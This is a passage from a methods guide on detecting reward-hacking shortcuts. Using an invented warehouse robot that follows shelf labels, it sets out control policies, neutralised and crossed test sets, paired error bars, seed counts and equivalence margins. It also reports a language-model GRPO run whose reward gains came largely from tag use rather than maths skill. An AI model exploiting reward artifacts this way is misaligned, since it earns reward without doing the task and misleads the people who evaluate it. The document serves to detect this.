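- A policy trained on the shaped reward is the one under investigation.
- A policy trained on the shaped reward with the artifact neutralised shows what the same reward produces when the artifact carries no information.

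The three trained policies should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps on the same number of tasks. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in the amount of training or data could be mistaken for an effect of the artifact. Xin, whose audit of multiple-choice questions is closest to this design, fixed the amount of data per subject for both policies.

Training the last policy with the labels on random shelves is better than training it without labels. Bare shelves are then equally new to this policy and the one under investigation, so a drop in performance that both share can't be due to a shortcut.

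The policy trained on the task reward alone may learn very little. If it never improves, it has no gain to lose, so we can't use it to test for shortcuts. Training it for longer, or on easier orders first, can make the comparison useful.

### The four test sets

Suppose the engineer writes 400 test orders and sets up each one in three ways. The original test has the label on the right shelf, the neutralised test has no labels, and the crossed test has the label on a wrong shelf. The order, the starting position and the goods stay the same, so each order serves as its own control. A fourth set of 400 orders, in another warehouse without labels, tests whether the policy learned anything useful outside the first building.

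The engineer computes the same two scores for all four systems, even those that never trained on the shaped reward. They also record where each run ended, to check whether the robot followed the label.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They give the share of orders for which the right item reached the packing table.

| System | Original | Neutralised | Crossed | New tasks |
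|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| Task reward alone | 46% | 41% | 33% | 27% |
| Shaped reward | 60% | 44% | 20% | 28% |
| Shaped reward, random labels | 54% | 53% | 52% | 33% |

The shaped policy gained 20 points on the original test but only 6 on the neutralised one, so 14 points of the gain did not carry over. If the shaped reward on the original test also rose by about 20 points, from 45% to 66% of its maximum, then the robot earned its extra reward by delivering goods, which is evidence against a faulty reward.

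The crossed test suggests that the shaped policy follows the labels. Suppose it drove to the labelled wrong shelf in 62% of its runs, compared with 22% for the base model. The base model failed in 63% of its runs, so if it had chosen among the three wrong shelves at random, it would have reached each in about 21% of its runs. It therefore had almost no preference for the labelled shelf, and training must have strengthened that preference.

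The results for the other two systems fit the same explanation. The policy trained on the task reward alone lost half of its small gain, as expected if the training cases, not the shaping, caused the loss. The policy trained with random labels kept all of its gain, so the missing labels did not make the task impossible or disrupt every trained robot.

#### How certain is the 14-point loss?

For each order, let d be the shaped policy's advantage over the base model on the original version minus its advantage on the neutralised version. Each run counts as 1 or 0, so d lies between −2 and 2, and its average over the 400 orders is 0.14. If its standard deviation is 0.7, the standard error is

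0.7 / √400 = 0.035

and the 95% interval is 14 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 14 ± 7 points. The loss is clearly above zero, but it could be anywhere from about a third of the gain to all of it.

Computing the differences separately for each order narrows the interval, which would be about ±10 points if we treated the four success rates as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences for this reason whenever two models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty.

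### What each explanation predicts

The table describes the shaped policy. "Reward" means the training reward, "measure" means the intended measure, and the last column lists the systems that should show the same fault.

| Explanation | Original | Neutralised | Crossed | New tasks | Also affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for the wrong thing | Reward gains more than measure | Same gap | Same gap, errors need not follow the artifact | Same gap if the fault applies there | Random-label policy, but not the task-reward policy if the shaping is at fault |
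| The training cases fit more than one policy | Both rise | Both fall, unless the policy can fall back on the task | Both fall, errors follow the artifact | Little gain without the artifact | Task-reward policy, but not the random-label policy |
| Training selects errors the model already made | Same faulty share of rewarded outputs as in the base model, prompt by prompt | Base model already relies on the artifact, if the trained policy does | Base model already makes errors that follow the artifact, if the trained policy does | No prediction | Base model |
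| Plain brittleness | Both rise | Both fall | Both fall, errors are scattered | Both fall | Task-reward policy, often the random-label policy |
| Shaping tied to old dynamics | Both rise | No loss | No loss | After retraining in a changed building, reward is high and measure is low | Random-label policy, but not the task-reward policy |

More than one explanation in the table can be true. Selection concerns where a behaviour came from, so it can occur with either a faulty reward or ambiguous cases. For example, if the verifier accepts wrong answers, and these make up the same share of accepted answers in the base model as in the trained model, then the reward is faulty and training has only selected behaviour the base model already had.

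Irrelevant changes also help identify a brittle policy. If repainting the floor lowers the score as much as removing the labels does, the missing labels probably weren't the reason the score fell.

#### Checking for old dynamics

For the last row, the engineer has to train a new policy in the changed building with the old reward. Testing the finished policy isn't enough, because a robot that has never encountered a locked door may fail at one whatever its reward was.

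Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled from the dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. Shaping stored from the old building can fail this test, as in the earlier locked-door example.

An engineer can often find this fault before retraining. Here, it is enough to score two runs with the old reward, one that fetches the goods by the long route and one that pushes at the door, and see that pushing scores higher.

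### When the instrument decides the result

All 32 scores depend on how the engineer samples the policy and reads its outputs. In a small experiment published in June 2026, one training run looked like a success or a failure depending on how it was measured.

The experimenter used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter language model on 100 school-level mathematics problems. In this run, the model earned reward if the last number in its output matched the answer. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5% when measured by the same rule on randomly sampled outputs. It fell from 46% to 32% when the trained model always chose the most probable next token and a larger model picked out the final answer.

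The two instruments differed in how they sampled answers and how they read them. Sampling explains most of the difference in scores before training, because the untrained model scored about 44% under the last-number rule when it always chose the most probable token.

A second run rewarded only correct answers inside designated tags. Accuracy under that rule rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of outputs with the tags rose from 42% to 89%. Under the last-number rule, accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, so most of the apparent progress in mathematics came from using the tags more often.

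Each run used a single seed, and the second instrument covered only 50 problems. The fall from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven answers. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% margin is about 19 points, so the apparent failure could be chance. Verma reports a larger reversal in a 14-billion-parameter model, which beat its base model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable token but trailed it by 23.6 points, averaged over four seeds, when both reasoned at length first.

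Hardware and software also affect scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran one model on five computing clusters and got scores up to 8 points apart on a test of 30 competition problems. When they re-evaluated several small models trained with reinforcement learning, the improvements on that test were entirely within the starting model's own range of scores.

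The engineer should therefore choose the sampling method, length limit, rule for extracting answers and hardware before the comparison, and use the same ones for all four systems. It also helps to read some outputs from each system by hand, because a rule that looks for tags will miss many of the base model's correct answers but few of the trained model's, which makes the gain from training look too large.

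### How many tasks the test needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks n that will detect a true difference δ with a given probability. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it is approximately

n = 7.84 × (standard deviation)² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 0.7, it takes about 200 tasks to detect a 14-point loss and more than 1,500 to detect a 5-point loss. The 400 orders in the example are enough to detect a loss of about 10 points.

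The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 400 orders came from 40 floor plans, with ten orders per plan, a robot that handled one plan badly would probably fail several of that plan's orders. In one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error. Even doubling it in the warehouse test would widen the interval to about ±14 points, which barely excludes zero.

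Running each order several times helps, but repeated runs of one order also form a cluster, so the engineer should average the runs of each order and compare the averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles clusters by resampling whole groups of related results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered calculations to more than two models, as this design requires.

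With so many scores, at least one comparison is likely to look striking by chance. If an engineer makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The engineer should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. A good choice is the shaped policy's lost gain minus the random-label policy's, which is 14 − (−1) = 15 points in the example. The base model's scores cancel out of this difference, so they are needed mainly to show where a behaviour came from.

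### Why one training run is not enough

The ±7-point interval describes one trained robot, which may be enough if the engineer only has to decide whether to use that robot. But a claim that the shaped reward leads to shortcuts is about every robot the same training could produce. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a trained agent to a single laboratory rat and the training algorithm to its subspecies.

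Training runs differ because of their seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the tasks and the actions the policy tries. If k runs are tested on the same n tasks, the variance of the average lost gain is roughly

σ²(runs) / k + σ²(tasks) / n

Adding tasks reduces only the second term. Testing one robot on ten thousand orders would measure its behavior almost perfectly, but would not show how the next robot would behave.

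Suppose three training runs lose 9, 14 and 19 points of their gains, an average of 14 with a standard deviation of 5. The usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval is too small for so few runs. Patterson and colleagues give 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. The interval is ±12 points for three runs and would be under ±4 for ten with the same standard deviation. Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because all the runs use the same ones.

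#### What researchers have found about seeds

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that results from a few runs can easily mislead. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs. Most published comparisons had used three or five runs, but reliable median scores required 50 to 100. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show what would happen with a different seed.

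Results from only a few runs can also look more consistent than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, compared results from 3 seeds with results from 20. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds because the first three runs had happened to agree.

Estimates of the variation between training runs differ for language models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding scores had a standard deviation of at most half a point across three seeds for a 32-billion-parameter model, and up to one point for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two training methods takes about 16 runs of each, and detecting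 a 2-point difference takes about 99 of each.

These figures are for overall scores. Reliance on an artifact can vary much more, as it did between training runs in the camera-angle and multiplication experiments, so a small spread in accuracy doesn't justify testing for shortcuts with a single seed.

A policy may learn a shortcut in some training runs but not in most. Patterson and colleagues found that a standard game-playing algorithm failed badly in about 5% of runs on one task. At that rate, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will include no failures, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

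The interquartile mean, a common summary, can also hide these runs because it drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it, mainly for combining scores across many games. If two of eight robots follow the labels, the interquartile mean of their crossed scores leaves out those two, so an engineer looking for shortcuts should report every run.

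Using the same list of seeds for each kind of training can reduce the noise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 shared seeds and compared its methods seed by seed. Sharing seeds helps only if each seed affects the methods in similar ways.

### Setting a margin for "no shortcut"

Suppose another shaped policy loses 3 points of its gain, with the same interval of ±7. The interval includes both zero and a loss of 10 points, so the result is not evidence that the policy is free of shortcuts. A smaller test would usually give a wider interval, which would be more likely to include zero even if the policy did use shortcuts.

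To support a claim that a policy uses no shortcut, the engineer has to decide before the test how large a loss is tolerable, as Zhang did with a margin of 1.5 points. The claim holds only if the upper confidence limit on the loss is below that margin. By convention, this is the one-sided 95% limit, which is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. With a margin of 5 points, the policy could lose a quarter of a 20-point gain and still pass. Here the estimated loss is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, so the limit is 3 + 1.645 × 3.5, or about 8.8 points, and the policy doesn't pass.

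If the true loss were zero, the engineer would need about 1,200 orders for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. This sample size accounts only for uncertainty about tasks, so a claim about the training method also requires enough training runs.

The crossed test needs its own margin because a policy that follows the label can pass the neutralised test. The engineer could require that the policy choose the wrong shelf with the label at most 5 percentage points more often than the random-label policy does.

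### Keeping the test out of training

Test results become too favourable if engineers use them to choose a policy. Suppose ten saved versions of a policy are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will look almost 4 points better than it is, on average. Agarwal and colleagues found this bias in published work, where some papers had reported the highest score reached during training and others the final score, a difference that affected results more than the choice of algorithm did.

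*MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to build machine-learning systems, avoids the problem by testing the final version from each of three seeds, without using test results to choose a version or a seed.

Crossed cases make good training data because they break the link between the label and the right shelf. But a robot trained on them may have learned only to ignore yellow labels, and could still follow another cue that happens to mark the right shelf. After this training, good results on similar cases show that the repair worked for that label. Testing for other shortcuts requires a different artifact.

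It is safest to divide the orders into three groups before making the changed versions: one for training, one for choosing settings and one kept unused until the final test. All versions of an order belong in the same group. If the robot trains on the labelled version of an order and is tested on the bare version, it may pass by remembering the right shelf instead of reading the number.
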